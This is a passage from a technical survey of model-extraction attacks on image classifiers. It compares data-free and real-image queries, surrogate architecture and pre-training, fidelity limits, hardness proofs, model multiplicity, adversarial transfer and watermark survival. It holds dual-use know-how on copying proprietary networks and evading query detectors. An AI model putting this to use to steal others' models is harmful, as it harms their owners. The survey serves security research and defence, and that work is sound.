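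| Example images | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random shapes | 85.92% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84.83% |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 85.82% |
| 10 unrelated classes from CIFAR-100 | 83.37% |
| 40 unrelated classes from CIFAR-100 | 90.51% |

Images of faces and house numbers worked no better here than drawn shapes, so using real images did not help in itself. Photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes added 4.6 points, but those from only ten classes did slightly worse than the shapes, so variety seems to matter. On CIFAR-100, the harder task, the surrogate reached 43.56% with shapes and 72.83% with CIFAR-10 photographs of similar things, about 29 points more. The target scored 78.52%.

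Sanyal and colleagues describe only the version with shapes as completely data-free. In the other versions, real photographs reach the target because the early training stage sends it some of the example images. But they also mark KnockoffNets as data-free in one comparison table, although that attack works by sending real photographs. Beetham and colleagues argue that even the drawn shapes break the "truly data-free" setting. Drawing triangles builds in a human idea of what images look like, but anyone can do it, and the attacker learns nothing about the target's task from it.

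Real data can matter even when the attacker uses it only to train the discriminator. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, attacked face-recognition models to reconstruct the faces in their training data. They trained surrogates on generated faces and the target's hard labels, and used public photographs of other people only to train the generator to produce realistic faces. This worked better than sending the public photographs to the target, because few of them resembled some of the people it was trained to recognise, and the surrogate got too few examples of those people. The attack would have been much harder without a public collection of faces, and many specialised tasks have no comparable collection.

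### Whether anyone would do this

Oliynyk and colleagues compared the number of queries in published attacks with the size of the target's training set. Attacks with real images mostly used between 0.01 and 1 query per training image, while data-free attacks with millions of queries used 100 or more, by their estimate. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 8 million queries is 160 per image, 20 million is 400, and 30 million is 600. The ratio can be lower than 100, as 2 million queries against MNIST's 60,000 training images is about 33 per image. At the minimum price Google charged in 2016, 20 million queries would have cost $10,000, but the caps that many services impose would stop most of these attacks long before that.

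Synthetic queries may also expose the attacker. *Model-Guardian* (2025) describes a defence that looks for artefacts, the small regularities that generators leave in their images. It runs each query through a pre-trained network and passes the resulting gradients, which discard most of the image's content but keep the artefacts, to a detector. The researchers say it works across different kinds of synthetic data, though that claim will need repeated testing as generators improve. The approach fills a gap left by PRADA, which looks for suspicious patterns among queries rather than suspicious images.

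Even a small amount of real data makes the attack more efficient. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave MAZE 100 of the target's training images to guide the generator, it needed between 2 and 24 times fewer queries, and the copies reached 97% to 100% of the target's accuracy. Truong and colleagues suggest first training the surrogate on whatever photographs are available, then using the generator only to improve it.

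Truong and colleagues built their method for the remaining targets, those whose data is truly out of reach. There is little evidence of how well these attacks work on such targets, because they were tested on small public images such as digits, clothes and traffic signs. Beetham and colleagues themselves call current data-free methods "very limited" in scaling to more useful or valuable problems.

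## How much it helps to know the target's architecture

Researchers disagree about whether a thief needs to know the target's architecture. Papers on side channels often treat this knowledge as a precondition for stealing a model. One of them introduced Cache Telepathy, an attack that infers a network's layout from its use of a shared processor cache. Work on surrogates suggests that a thief can do without this knowledge. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues tabulate 44 papers on stealing image classifiers. By a count of their table, 21 papers used only surrogates whose architecture differed from the target's, 6 used only surrogates with the same architecture, 13 used both kinds, and 4 were unclear.

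Pal and colleagues write that an attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture but gets the best results when the surrogate's architecture matches it. They used matching architectures in their main experiments.

Many attacks have succeeded even though the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's, but a matching architecture might still have improved them. Testing this requires experiments that vary the surrogate's architecture while holding the target, the queries and the training fixed.

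### Surrogates that are too simple or too complex

*PRADA* describes such an experiment on MNIST digits. The researchers trained targets with five architectures, from a single layer with 7,851 weights to five layers with 488,571, and attacked each with surrogates of all five architectures. Every network started from random weights. The researchers ran each attack ten times and generated the queries with Papernot and colleagues' augmentation method, which doubled the set of images seven times.

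Agreement between surrogate and target almost always stayed about the same or improved when the surrogate was at least as complex as the target. With a simpler surrogate, agreement fell, sometimes to less than it had been before the attacker added any altered images.

A one-layer surrogate shows why. It can draw only flat borders between classes. Suppose a target with two inputs answers "yes" on (1, 0) and (0, 1) and "no" on (0, 0) and (1, 1). A surrogate with the score $s(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\beta$, which answers "yes" when the score is positive, can't reproduce this, because

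$$s(1,0)+s(0,1)=w_1+w_2+2\beta=s(0,0)+s(1,1).$$

The left side would have to be positive and the right side zero or negative. More queries don't help, since no choice of weights fits even these four answers.

Extra complexity can hurt too. Pal and colleagues built small, medium and large networks with two, three and four blocks of convolutional layers, and tried every pairing of target and surrogate on four tasks. The attacker sent the target ImageNet photographs and received only class names. The table shows percentage fidelity for three of the tasks.

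| Task | Target | Small surrogate | Middle surrogate | Large surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Small | 87.15 | 80.15 | 75.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Middle | 81.50 | 84.17 | 79.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Large | 79.83 | 73.35 | 84.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 78.34 | 76.83 | 74.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Middle | 80.66 | 81.57 | 81.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 74.34 | 79.17 | 78.82 |
| Traffic signs | Small | 95.02 | 92.30 | 86.88 |
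| Traffic signs | Middle | 90.08 | 91.42 | 91.28 |
| Traffic signs | Large | 80.95 | 86.50 | 84.69 |

On the fourth task, MNIST, every pairing scored between 96.75% and 98.81%, and the matched surrogate was best each time. Over all four tasks, it was best in 9 of 12 comparisons. When it won, it beat the next best surrogate by 2.7 to 7.0 points on the clothing task and by at most 2.7 points on the others. In the three comparisons it lost, it was behind by less than two points.

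Against small targets, the large surrogate scored 12 points lower than the matched surrogate on the clothes and 8 points lower on the traffic signs. This conflicts with *PRADA*'s finding that extra complexity is mostly harmless. Pal and colleagues blame overfitting, in which a large network fits the answers it received but generalises poorly from them. The queries may also explain some of the disagreement between the papers, since *PRADA* derived its queries from real digits and Pal and colleagues used unrelated photographs.

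Chance probably also accounts for some of it. Against the large clothing classifier, the middle surrogate did worse than the small one, which we wouldn't expect from either overfitting or a lack of capacity. The paper gives one figure per pairing and no measure of how much it would vary between training runs.

### Fooling the target

Architecture had a much larger effect when the attacker wanted adversarial examples. In the same experiment, *PRADA* made adversarial examples with each surrogate and measured the share that fooled the target. The second column below gives this share for a matched surrogate. The other columns give the relative change, in per cent, for surrogates with a different number of layers.

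| Target | Matched surrogate | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 99.4% | – | −0.7 | −34.8 | −46.7 | −38.4 |
| 2 layers | 64.6% | −70.0 | – | −73.5 | −75.5 | −61.0 |
| 3 layers | 78.4% | −85.2 | −84.9 | – | −49.4 | −52.9 |
| 4 layers | 36.3% | −72.2 | −58.1 | −24.8 | – | −0.3 |
| 5 layers | 15.5% | −67.7 | −67.1 | −29.7 | +8.4 | – |

Transferability fell in 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs of surrogate and target. *PRADA* calls all 19 falls significant, but two were under 1%. The other 17 ranged from 25% to 85%. Against the three-layer target, for example, replacing the matched surrogate with a one-layer surrogate cut transferability from 78.4% to about 12%.

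Adversarial examples from more complex surrogates also transferred less well, even when those surrogates agreed with the target on ordinary digits. The four- and five-layer networks were nearly interchangeable. They have almost the same number of weights and differ by one convolutional layer, so a surrogate with an architecture similar to the target's may be good enough. Even with the same architecture as its target, the five-layer surrogate produced examples that fooled the target only 15.5% of the time.

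Two models can agree on every test image and still have different weaknesses. Suppose two features are always (1, 1) in images of one class and (0, 0) in images of the other. The target uses only the first feature, and the surrogate uses only the second. Fidelity on real images is 100%, but an attacker who changes the second feature from 1 to 0 fools the surrogate but not the target. Networks with the same architecture may be more likely to rely on the same features, which would explain the pattern in the table.

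A study of a different kind of attacker also suggests that architecture matters most when the attack depends on gradients. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, considered a network that several parties train together. Each participant holds the first layers, and a central server holds the rest. The server gives no predictions, but it must send back gradients so that participants can train their layers. The attacker is a malicious participant who already has the first layers and tries to copy the server's.

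The researchers tested five attacks. One of them, gradient matching, trains the surrogate to reproduce the target's gradients. For an input $x$, a label $y$ and the training loss $\ell$, it minimises

$$\big\lVert\nabla_x\,\ell(\hat f(x),y)-\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

Gradient matching gave 99.87% fidelity on CIFAR-10 when the surrogate had the correct architecture and only two layers were on the server. Li and colleagues then made the surrogate longer, shorter, wider or narrower than the target. Gradient matching failed, but the other four attacks worked about as well as before.

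Gradients are harder to reproduce than answers. The functions $f(x)=x$ and $\hat f(x)=x+0.01\sin(100x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1, while the slope of the second, $1+\cos(100x)$, varies between 0 and 2. A surrogate with a different architecture could likewise approximate the target's outputs without approximating its gradients. Common methods for making adversarial examples follow the surrogate's gradients, so this mismatch may limit how well the examples transfer to the target.

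### Five factors in one experiment

The broadest of these experiments is in *Attackers Can Do Better*. Oliynyk and colleagues observe that most earlier comparisons recommended a surrogate at least as complex as the target, while a few found that more complex surrogates did worse. They argue that attackers should not base the surrogate's complexity on the target's, because the target's owner may have chosen a far larger network than the task needs.

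Their three targets were the CIFAR-10 classifiers from the opening section: a SimpleNet and a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and a ResNet-34 pre-trained on ImageNet. They ran 180 attacks against each target, one for every combination of three surrogate architectures, three image sources, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries. The images came from CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 (a different collection with the same ten classes) or an image generator. The targets returned only class names.

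The surrogates were SimpleNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. The SimpleNet surrogates started from random weights, while both ResNets started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so only a comparison between the two ResNets isolates the effect of architecture. The table shows how many points of fidelity the attacker gained by using ResNet-34 instead of ResNet-18, with CIFAR-10 images chosen at random.

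| Queries | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.30 | −3.76 | −0.89 |
| 5,000 | −1.11 | −1.30 | +1.97 |
| 10,000 | −0.26 | −0.50 | +0.42 |
| 20,000 | +0.17 | −0.01 | +1.03 |
| 45,000 | +0.24 | +0.10 | +1.40 |

Neither surrogate matches the SimpleNet target, so that column shows the effect of size alone. The gain is smaller against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch than against SimpleNet at every budget, though it should be larger if matching the architecture helped. The gain is largest against the pre-trained ResNet-34, where surrogate and target share both an architecture and ImageNet pre-training.

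Results with the other images were more mixed. With CINIC-10 images, ResNet-34's gain was 0.1 to 3.9 points larger against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch than against SimpleNet at four of the five budgets. With generated images, there was no clear pattern. Matching the target's architecture may therefore help slightly, but not consistently enough to rely on.

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the surrogate should suit the attacker's data, with a larger network for more images or harder ones. Their evidence is stronger for the number of images than for their difficulty. On CIFAR-10 images, the smaller ResNet-18 did better than ResNet-34 against all three targets with 1,000 queries, and ResNet-34 did better against all three with 45,000. On the harder CINIC-10 images, ResNet-34 did better in 11 of 15 comparisons. On the generated images, which were easier, ResNet-18 did better at the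 two smallest query counts. But ResNet-34 did better against every target with 45,000 generated images, so a larger network can be justified even for easy images when there are enough of them.

The researchers judged difficulty by comparing the surrogate's fidelity on held-out images from the attacker's collection with its fidelity on the test set. With 45,000 queries to SimpleNet, a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on CINIC-10 scored 76.02% on the attacker's images and 87.83% on the test set. One trained on generated images scored 90.80% on the attacker's images but only 78.78% on the test set. An attacker who saw only the scores on their own images would choose the second surrogate, even though it is the worse copy.

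The target's accuracy also mattered. Surrogates with the target's architecture, trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, reached 90.61%, 93.50% and 96.84% fidelity against targets that were 91.76%, 93.61% and 97.14% accurate. These surrogates copied correct answers much better than mistakes, so a target with fewer mistakes was easier to copy. The target's accuracy isn't a strict limit on fidelity, although Oliynyk and colleagues call it a limit. Their ResNet-34 surrogate agreed with SimpleNet on 91.95% of the test images, slightly more than SimpleNet's accuracy.

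The last factor was the choice of queries. Active learning on generated images, with a ResNet-18 surrogate, raised fidelity by 3.3 to 5.2 points at 10,000 queries. With 1,000 or 5,000 queries, it sometimes lowered fidelity, perhaps because the early surrogate was too poor to rank the remaining images.

### Pre-trained weights

Pre-training mattered far more than architecture when the attacker made few queries. After 1,000 queries with CIFAR-10 images, a SimpleNet surrogate agreed with the SimpleNet target on only 50.39% of test images, even though their architectures matched. That is 31 points behind the pre-trained ResNet-18 in the opening example. After 45,000 queries, the gap had shrunk to about one point. The ResNet is also a different and larger network, so the gap isn't all due to pre-training, but pre-training should help most when the surrogate has few answers to learn from.

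In an extreme case studied by Li and colleagues, the attacker has some of the target's own weights. When the server held five of the eleven layers, a surrogate that started from the target's early layers reached 90.82% accuracy with 1,000 of the target's training images and no queries. A network trained from scratch on the same number of images reached 49.64%.

A shared starting point may also help the surrogate reproduce the target's mistakes. The next table gives the share of each target's mistakes that the surrogate repeated after 45,000 queries with CIFAR-10 images. Oliynyk and colleagues report the figures for matched architectures, and the rest follow from their other results.

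| Surrogate | SimpleNet target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 43.6% | 48.0% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained | 22.7% | 29.9% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 19.4% | 21.1% | 51.4% |

The ResNet-34 surrogate repeated 51.4% of the target's mistakes when the target was also pre-trained and 21.1% when it wasn't, although the architecture was the same in both cases. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that similar training produces similar mistakes, but there are other possible explanations. The pre-trained target made only 286 mistakes, and many of them may have been on ambiguous images that would mislead any network. The SimpleNet surrogate made more mistakes of its own than the ResNets did, so it would share more of them with the target by chance.

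With 45,000 generated images, the SimpleNet surrogate reached about 68% fidelity against both targets trained from scratch, but only 51.01% against the pre-trained one. On the same images, the pre-trained ResNet-18 surrogate did better against all three, reaching 78.78% and 77.28% against the targets trained from scratch and 74.00% against the pre-trained one. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an attacker should train the surrogate the way the owner trained the target, but these results don't support that as a general rule, since the pre-trained surrogate did better even against targets trained from scratch.

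*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* used Knockoff Nets to test the effects of architecture and pre-training. The attacker sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs, received full probabilities, and trained a ResNet-34 or VGG-16 surrogate that had been pre-trained on ImageNet. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Target | Target's accuracy | ResNet-34 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pre-trained ResNet-34 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 90.1 |
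| Traffic signs, five layers from scratch | 91.5 | 54.5 | 56.2 |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained ResNet-34 | 94.6 | 88.2 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-10, nine layers from scratch | 84.5 | 61.4 | 64.7 |

When the target was a pre-trained ResNet-34, a VGG-16 surrogate scored about five points lower than the matching surrogate, but the attack still worked well. Both surrogates did much worse against the smaller targets trained from scratch, retaining between 59% and 76% of the target's accuracy.

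The researchers attribute this partly to the difference in architecture, but the experiment can't isolate its effect, because those targets also differed from the pre-trained ones in starting weights and optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training). Neither ResNet-34 nor VGG-16 matches those targets' architecture, so these rows don't show how well a matched surrogate would have done.

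Oliynyk and colleagues found that training a model from scratch didn't make it harder to steal when the attacker had suitable images. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, pre-trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 surrogates reached 93.40% and 93.50% fidelity against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. The attacker's images may explain why the results differ so much. A target pre-trained on ImageNet has learned features that suit ImageNet photographs, so its answers to them may be more informative than those of a network trained only on traffic signs.

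The benefit of pre-training is easy to overstate when the pre-training data resembles the target's. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an earlier study in which attacks became much weaker without pre-trained weights, but those weights came from data that overlapped with the target's training images.

### When a match matters

To train an accurate surrogate, the attacker needs a network with enough capacity for the task and, if possible, good starting weights. The VGG-16 surrogate scored five points lower than the ResNet-34 surrogate, which matched the target's architecture. This doesn't show that the match caused the gap, since ResNet-34 may simply be the better network for these tasks.

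Giving the surrogate the same architecture as the target raises fidelity by a few points in some experiments and not at all in others. A match could matter more to an attacker who wants to reproduce the target's mistakes, though shared pre-training seems to explain the results on mistakes at least as well as shared architecture does.

The evidence that matching the target's architecture helps is strongest for transferability, but it comes mainly from *PRADA*'s small digit classifiers. A match isn't essential even there. Papernot and colleagues didn't know the architecture of MetaMind's digit classifier, yet most of their adversarial examples fooled it. Oliynyk and colleagues also measured transferability, but they got only 0% to 16% with a method that makes very small changes to the inputs, and they didn't compare architectures.

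The side-channel papers' claim is therefore too strong for surrogate training. Knowing the architecture may add a few points of fidelity and probably gives better adversarial examples, but an attacker can copy the target's behaviour without it. Recovering the weights directly does require the architecture, because the attacker has to know which weights to solve for.

It is unclear how far these results extend to larger models. The targets were convolutional or fully connected networks, none larger than ResNet-34, which has 21 million weights, and most of the images were 32 pixels square or smaller. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a model trained on a billion images and about nine times as large as ResNet-34, and Oliynyk and colleagues list that attack among those with a mismatched architecture. But without a matched surrogate for comparison, we can't tell how much the mismatch hurt the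 attack.

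## How close a trained copy gets to its target

An attacker who knows the target's architecture, training images and training settings may still not end up with the same network. Jagielski and colleagues simulated an attacker with all of this knowledge, and the copies disagreed with the target on about one test image in fifteen.

### Why repeated training gives different networks

Training pushes a surrogate to match the target's answers on the inputs it sees, and many sets of weights can do that. Suppose the surrogate computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the attacker has queried the target once, with the input (1, 1), and received the answer 1. Because the two input numbers are equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. If the weights start at (0, 0), they end at (0.5, 0.5). If they start at (0.6, 0), they end at (0.8, 0.2). Both surrogates reproduce the target's answer, but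 on the input (1, 0) the first outputs 0.5 and the second 0.8.

Real networks usually start from random weights, so the same thing happens across millions of weights. The order of the data matters too. Gradient descent works through the examples in small random batches $B$ and updates the weights $\theta$ after each one:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_\theta H_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $H_i$ the loss on example $i$. Each step starts from the weights that the previous batch left behind, so a different order leads to different weights.

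The last source of randomness is the graphics processor (GPU). It adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs, and rounds after each addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. Most rounding differences are far smaller, but thousands of training steps can amplify them.

To measure these effects, Jagielski and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, on which their networks were about 90% accurate. They trained surrogates on the target's answers and controlled two seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting weights and the order of the batches. They repeated each run ten times. The table shows percentage agreement on ordinary test images, on adversarial examples made against the target, and on random noise.

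| Inputs | Both seeds match the target's | Only batch order matches | Only starting weights match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 67.1 |
| Random noise | 65.7 | 60.2 | 59.0 | 60.2 |

<br>

On the test images, matching the random seeds hardly affected how often the copy agreed with its target. Matching only one seed gave slightly lower agreement than matching neither, probably by chance. On the other inputs, matching both seeds raised agreement by 5.5 to 8.3 points, but matching one didn't help, perhaps because one remaining source of randomness is enough to make training produce a different model.

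A gap remains even with both seeds fixed, and Jagielski and colleagues attribute it to the GPU alone. Differences in the training labels could also contribute. The surrogates learned from the target's answers, whereas the target had presumably learned from the true labels, and these differ wherever the target misclassified a training image. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from GPU rounding.

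Training can achieve higher fidelity than 93.4%, the widely cited figure for an attacker who doesn't know the seeds. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes that figure as the maximum such an attacker reached. In preliminary experiments with the same dataset, Jagielski and colleagues themselves raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5% by also matching the target's gradients. With 4,000 queries and the MixMatch method, their surrogates reached 93.99% fidelity on CIFAR-10 and 97.61% on house numbers, where the targets were 95.75% and 97.36% accurate. Fidelity seems to depend heavily on how often the target makes mistakes, so a limit measured on one task is a poor guide to the limit on another.

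An agreement of 93.4% is also less useful than it looks to an attacker who wants the surrogate to repeat the target's mistakes. If the target and surrogate are each right on 90% of the images, the surrogate can repeat at most 67% of the target's errors.

Most of the disagreements are on unusual images. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the test images by how typical they were of their class and compared the answers of all 90 networks from the experiment. With the two best ranking methods, nearly all the networks gave the same answer for each image in roughly the more typical half.

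### What the hardness proofs assume

The same paper also contains theoretical limits, which concern networks that someone has built or chosen to be difficult. The opening section described one of them, a network of only 12 neurons that takes about four billion queries to copy exactly. Its building block is a bump made from three ReLU neurons:

$$T(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac{a+b}{2}\right).$$

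$T$ is zero outside the interval from $a$ to $b$ and peaks halfway between them, at a height of $(b-a)/2$. The construction scales the bump to a height of 1 and places one on each of $k$ input numbers. It then adds up the bumps, subtracts $k-1$ and applies a last ReLU. The result can be positive only if every one of the $k$ inputs lies inside its interval, so the network outputs zero everywhere except in one small box. (The paper divides each bump by $b-a$, which makes it only half as high as the proof needs. Doubling it repairs the argument.)

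With two inputs and four possible intervals for each, there are 16 boxes and so 16 possible networks. A query in the wrong box returns zero and rules out only one network. With $k$ inputs and $p$ intervals for each, there are $p^k$ possible networks, and in the worst case the attacker has to try essentially all of them.

This proof assumes that the attacker sees only the network's outputs and wants a copy that is right on every input. An attacker who needs only high fidelity on random inputs can copy the same network easily, because a copy that always outputs zero agrees with it on all but about one input in $p^k$.

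Jagielski and colleagues prove that even checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof uses one member of that family, subset sum, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

A network can check whether a selection from the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 adds up to a target $T$. Its inputs $x_1,\dots,x_4$ are each 0 or 1 and determine which numbers are included in the sum $s=3x_1+5x_2+8x_3+13x_4$. The network then applies a bump function that is non-zero only when $s$ is between $T-\tfrac12$ and $T+\tfrac12$. With $T=11$, the output is non-zero for exactly one input, (1, 0, 1, 0), because $3+8=11$. With $T=12$, no selection works, so the output is always zero. Deciding whether this network is equivalent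 to one that always outputs zero therefore means solving the subset sum problem. Trying every selection is easy with four numbers, but with 100 numbers there are about $10^{30}$ selections.

Even someone who can read the weights of both networks has no fast test of equivalence that works for every pair of networks. An attacker could still obtain an equivalent copy.

The result most relevant to surrogates comes from Das and co-authors, whom Jagielski and colleagues cite. It covers statistical-query algorithms, which learn about the data only through noisy averages. Jagielski and colleagues count gradient descent among these because it averages gradients over many examples. To learn a deep network with random weights, such an algorithm needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth. If the number doubled with each layer, 20 layers would multiply it by about a million. The informal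 statement of the result doesn't specify the growth rate, so it gives no query count for any particular network.

Companies sell trained networks, however, not networks with random weights. Gradient descent produced the target from a finite set of examples, so the target must be a function that gradient descent can learn. This is a good reason to expect that a surrogate can match the target's accuracy with a similar amount of data. It is a weaker reason to expect the surrogate to make the same mistakes, since those depend partly on chance during training.

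High fidelity on realistic images is also much easier to reach than functional equivalence, because such images occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. On random noise, agreement falls to between 59% and 66%, even for ordinary trained networks. Direct recovery avoids the statistical-query limit because it examines individual answers precisely instead of averaging over them.

### Many models that fit equally well

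If many different networks reproduce the target's answers equally well, it isn't obvious what an attacker has copied. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* examines this question. It starts from the Rashomon set, which contains every model $h$ whose error rate $\hat R(h)$ is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of a reference model $h_0$:

$$S_\varepsilon(h_0)=\{h:\hat R(h)<\hat R(h_0)+\varepsilon\}.$$

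Two measures describe how much the models in this set disagree over $n$ test cases:

$$\text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in S_\varepsilon}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)],\qquad \text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{h\in S_\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)].$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model differs from the reference model. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model differs from it. Suppose ten people apply for a loan, and each of ten alternative models reverses the reference model's decision for a different applicant. Discrepancy is then 10%, while ambiguity is 100%.

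Nobody can list every network in a Rashomon set, so the researchers sampled from it. They used two attacks, the adaptive version of Knockoff Nets and one that trains a surrogate on the probabilities the target returns for a fixed set of inputs. For each attack and dataset, they trained one surrogate with the target's architecture, then created variants of it by dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units. They made 5,000 variants, or 500 for the text classifier, at each of ten dropout rates from 1% to 10%.

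| Task | Attack | Fidelity | Lowest ambiguity | Highest ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | Knockoff Nets | about 96% | 30.3% | 72.0% |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | Fixed queries | about 96% | 32.9% | 73.7% |
| Tone of financial news | Knockoff Nets | 92.3–93.1% | 14.2% | 86.8% |
| Tone of financial news | Fixed queries | 93.1–94.5% | 15.2% | 77.2% |

Ambiguity can be high even when every variant is close to the reference. On the X-rays, discrepancy stayed below 4.35%, so no variant differed from the reference on more than about one image in 23. For a classifier that predicts from census data whether someone has moved home, ambiguity reached 100% while discrepancy was close to zero. This can happen because ambiguity rises with the number of variants. If each of 5,000 variants changed a random 0.1% of the answers, the chance that a given person got the same answer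 from all of them would be $0.999^{5000}$, or about 0.7%.

An attacker normally uses one surrogate, not 5,000, so discrepancy is the more relevant measure. Fidelity also limits discrepancy, because two models that each agree with the target on 96% of cases can disagree with each other on at most 8%. The largest practical effect in the study was on a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. At low dropout rates, its discrepancy was between 8% and 10%, so choosing a different but apparently similar copy could change the prediction for up to a tenth of the people. The gap in treatment between White and Black people also varied among the copies for income and employment.

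The study concludes that high fidelity doesn't make a copy interchangeable with its target. The evidence supports this, but it comes from one target and one surrogate for each attack and dataset. The dropout variants may also differ from what an attacker would get by training again. The researchers expect a fuller search to find more variation.

They also question whether a high-fidelity copy puts the thief in an economic position comparable to the owner's. This doubt is less convincing. If the owner retrained the target from new random weights, the new network would also treat some people differently, and the owner could probably still sell its predictions. A thief who sells predictions needs a copy of similar quality, but it may not matter exactly which inputs the copy gets wrong. That matters more to someone who has to know what the target itself will do with a particular input.

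### What the attacker can do with the copy

Someone who makes adversarial examples is in that position, and the low agreement on such examples in the Fashion-MNIST experiment is a reason for caution. That agreement doesn't measure transferability, though, because the examples were made using the target instead of the surrogate.

Even adversarial examples that rarely transfer to the target can be enough for an attacker who can try several times and needs only one success, such as a spammer. In *PRADA*, the five-layer surrogate's examples fooled its target only 15.5% of the time. If the attempts were independent, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one of 20 such examples would succeed. Real attempts are probably not independent, since the same surrogate produces all the examples.

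Another use is membership inference, an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the target's training data. Networks tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, so an unusually confident answer is a sign of membership. Jagielski and colleagues argue that a copy helps with this if it closely reproduces the target's confidence, but they report no measurements.

Fidelity, as most papers measure it, doesn't show whether a copy meets that condition, because it compares only the predicted classes. In the multiplicity study, variants of a classifier for medical scans agreed with the target about 92% of the time, but the probabilities they gave to the same scan varied substantially. A surrogate trained on hard labels has even less information to learn from.

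An attacker might also examine the copy's inner layers for information that the target wasn't meant to learn, such as a person's sex. Jagielski and colleagues list this as a use for functionally equivalent copies. But a surrogate's inner layers come from its own training, so an attacker may learn little from them about the target's.

Many attackers don't need to copy the whole model. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an experiment by Okada and co-authors in which a surrogate had to copy only some of the target's classes. It scored higher than a surrogate that had to copy all the classes with the same number of queries. A surrogate's average score over all classes may therefore understate the threat to the few classes an attacker wants.

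### Testing whether a network is a copy

The owner of a target network can plant a watermark in it to help show later that a suspiciously similar network is a copy. The owner chooses a trigger set, typically about a hundred images, and trains the target to give each image a particular wrong label. If a suspect network gives the same wrong labels, it probably derives from the target.

Stealing a model's weights also copies its watermark, but a surrogate learns only from the answers to the attacker's own queries, which are unlikely to include the watermark's trigger images. *CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) adds that attackers prefer natural and informative inputs, so triggers unrelated to the task tend not to pass to the surrogate.

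Pautov and colleagues tested four watermarks on ResNet-34 classifiers. The attacker had the target's training images and architecture, and trained a surrogate on soft labels, hard labels, or the mixture described earlier of the target's answers and the true labels. The table shows the percentage of trigger images that received the owner's label on CIFAR-10.

| Watermark | Target | Copy, soft labels | Copy, hard labels | Copy, mixture |
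|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled (EWE) | 26.88 | 51.01 | 36.05 | 1.64 |
| Randomised smoothing | 95.67 | 7.67 | 6.33 | 3.00 |
| Margin-based | 100.00 | 82.00 | 51.33 | 72.67 |
| Pautov and colleagues' | 100.00 | 85.10 | 73.70 | 78.00 |

Randomised smoothing guarantees that small changes to the target's weights won't remove the watermark, but the guarantee doesn't apply to a surrogate, which isn't a slightly altered version of the target. The entangled watermark ties the trigger images to the features the network uses for its real task. It passed to some copies, but it barely worked in the target itself, and the mixture attack removed it. The margin-based watermark keeps the target's decision boundaries well away from the trigger images. It survived better, but only 32% of it remained when the surrogate used a different architecture, VGG11.

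The method of Pautov and colleagues needs no special training. They blend two images of different classes and keep the blend if the target assigns it to a third class. They then add random noise to the target's weights to make 64 altered networks, and accept the blend only if all 64 classify it as the target does. They expect a classification that survives these changes to survive stealing too. A VGG11 surrogate kept 80.1% of the watermark, and a surrogate trained on house numbers instead of CIFAR-10 images kept 77.7%.

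They also offer a probabilistic guarantee, but it guarantees almost nothing at the settings they used, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments. The guarantee holds with a probability of at least $(1-\alpha)^n$, which is only 0.6% with $\alpha=0.05$ and $n=100$ trigger images. It also covers only networks whose weights lie within a distance of 40 from the target's, and the stolen copies they measured were between 45 and 82 away.

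A test of ownership must also avoid flagging networks that weren't stolen. Pautov and colleagues tried their trigger sets on networks trained on CIFAR-10 without copying the owner's network, and these gave the owner's label to 53.3% to 58.2% of the images. Networks trained on house numbers did so for only about 13%. Much of the agreement therefore comes from shared training data rather than theft.

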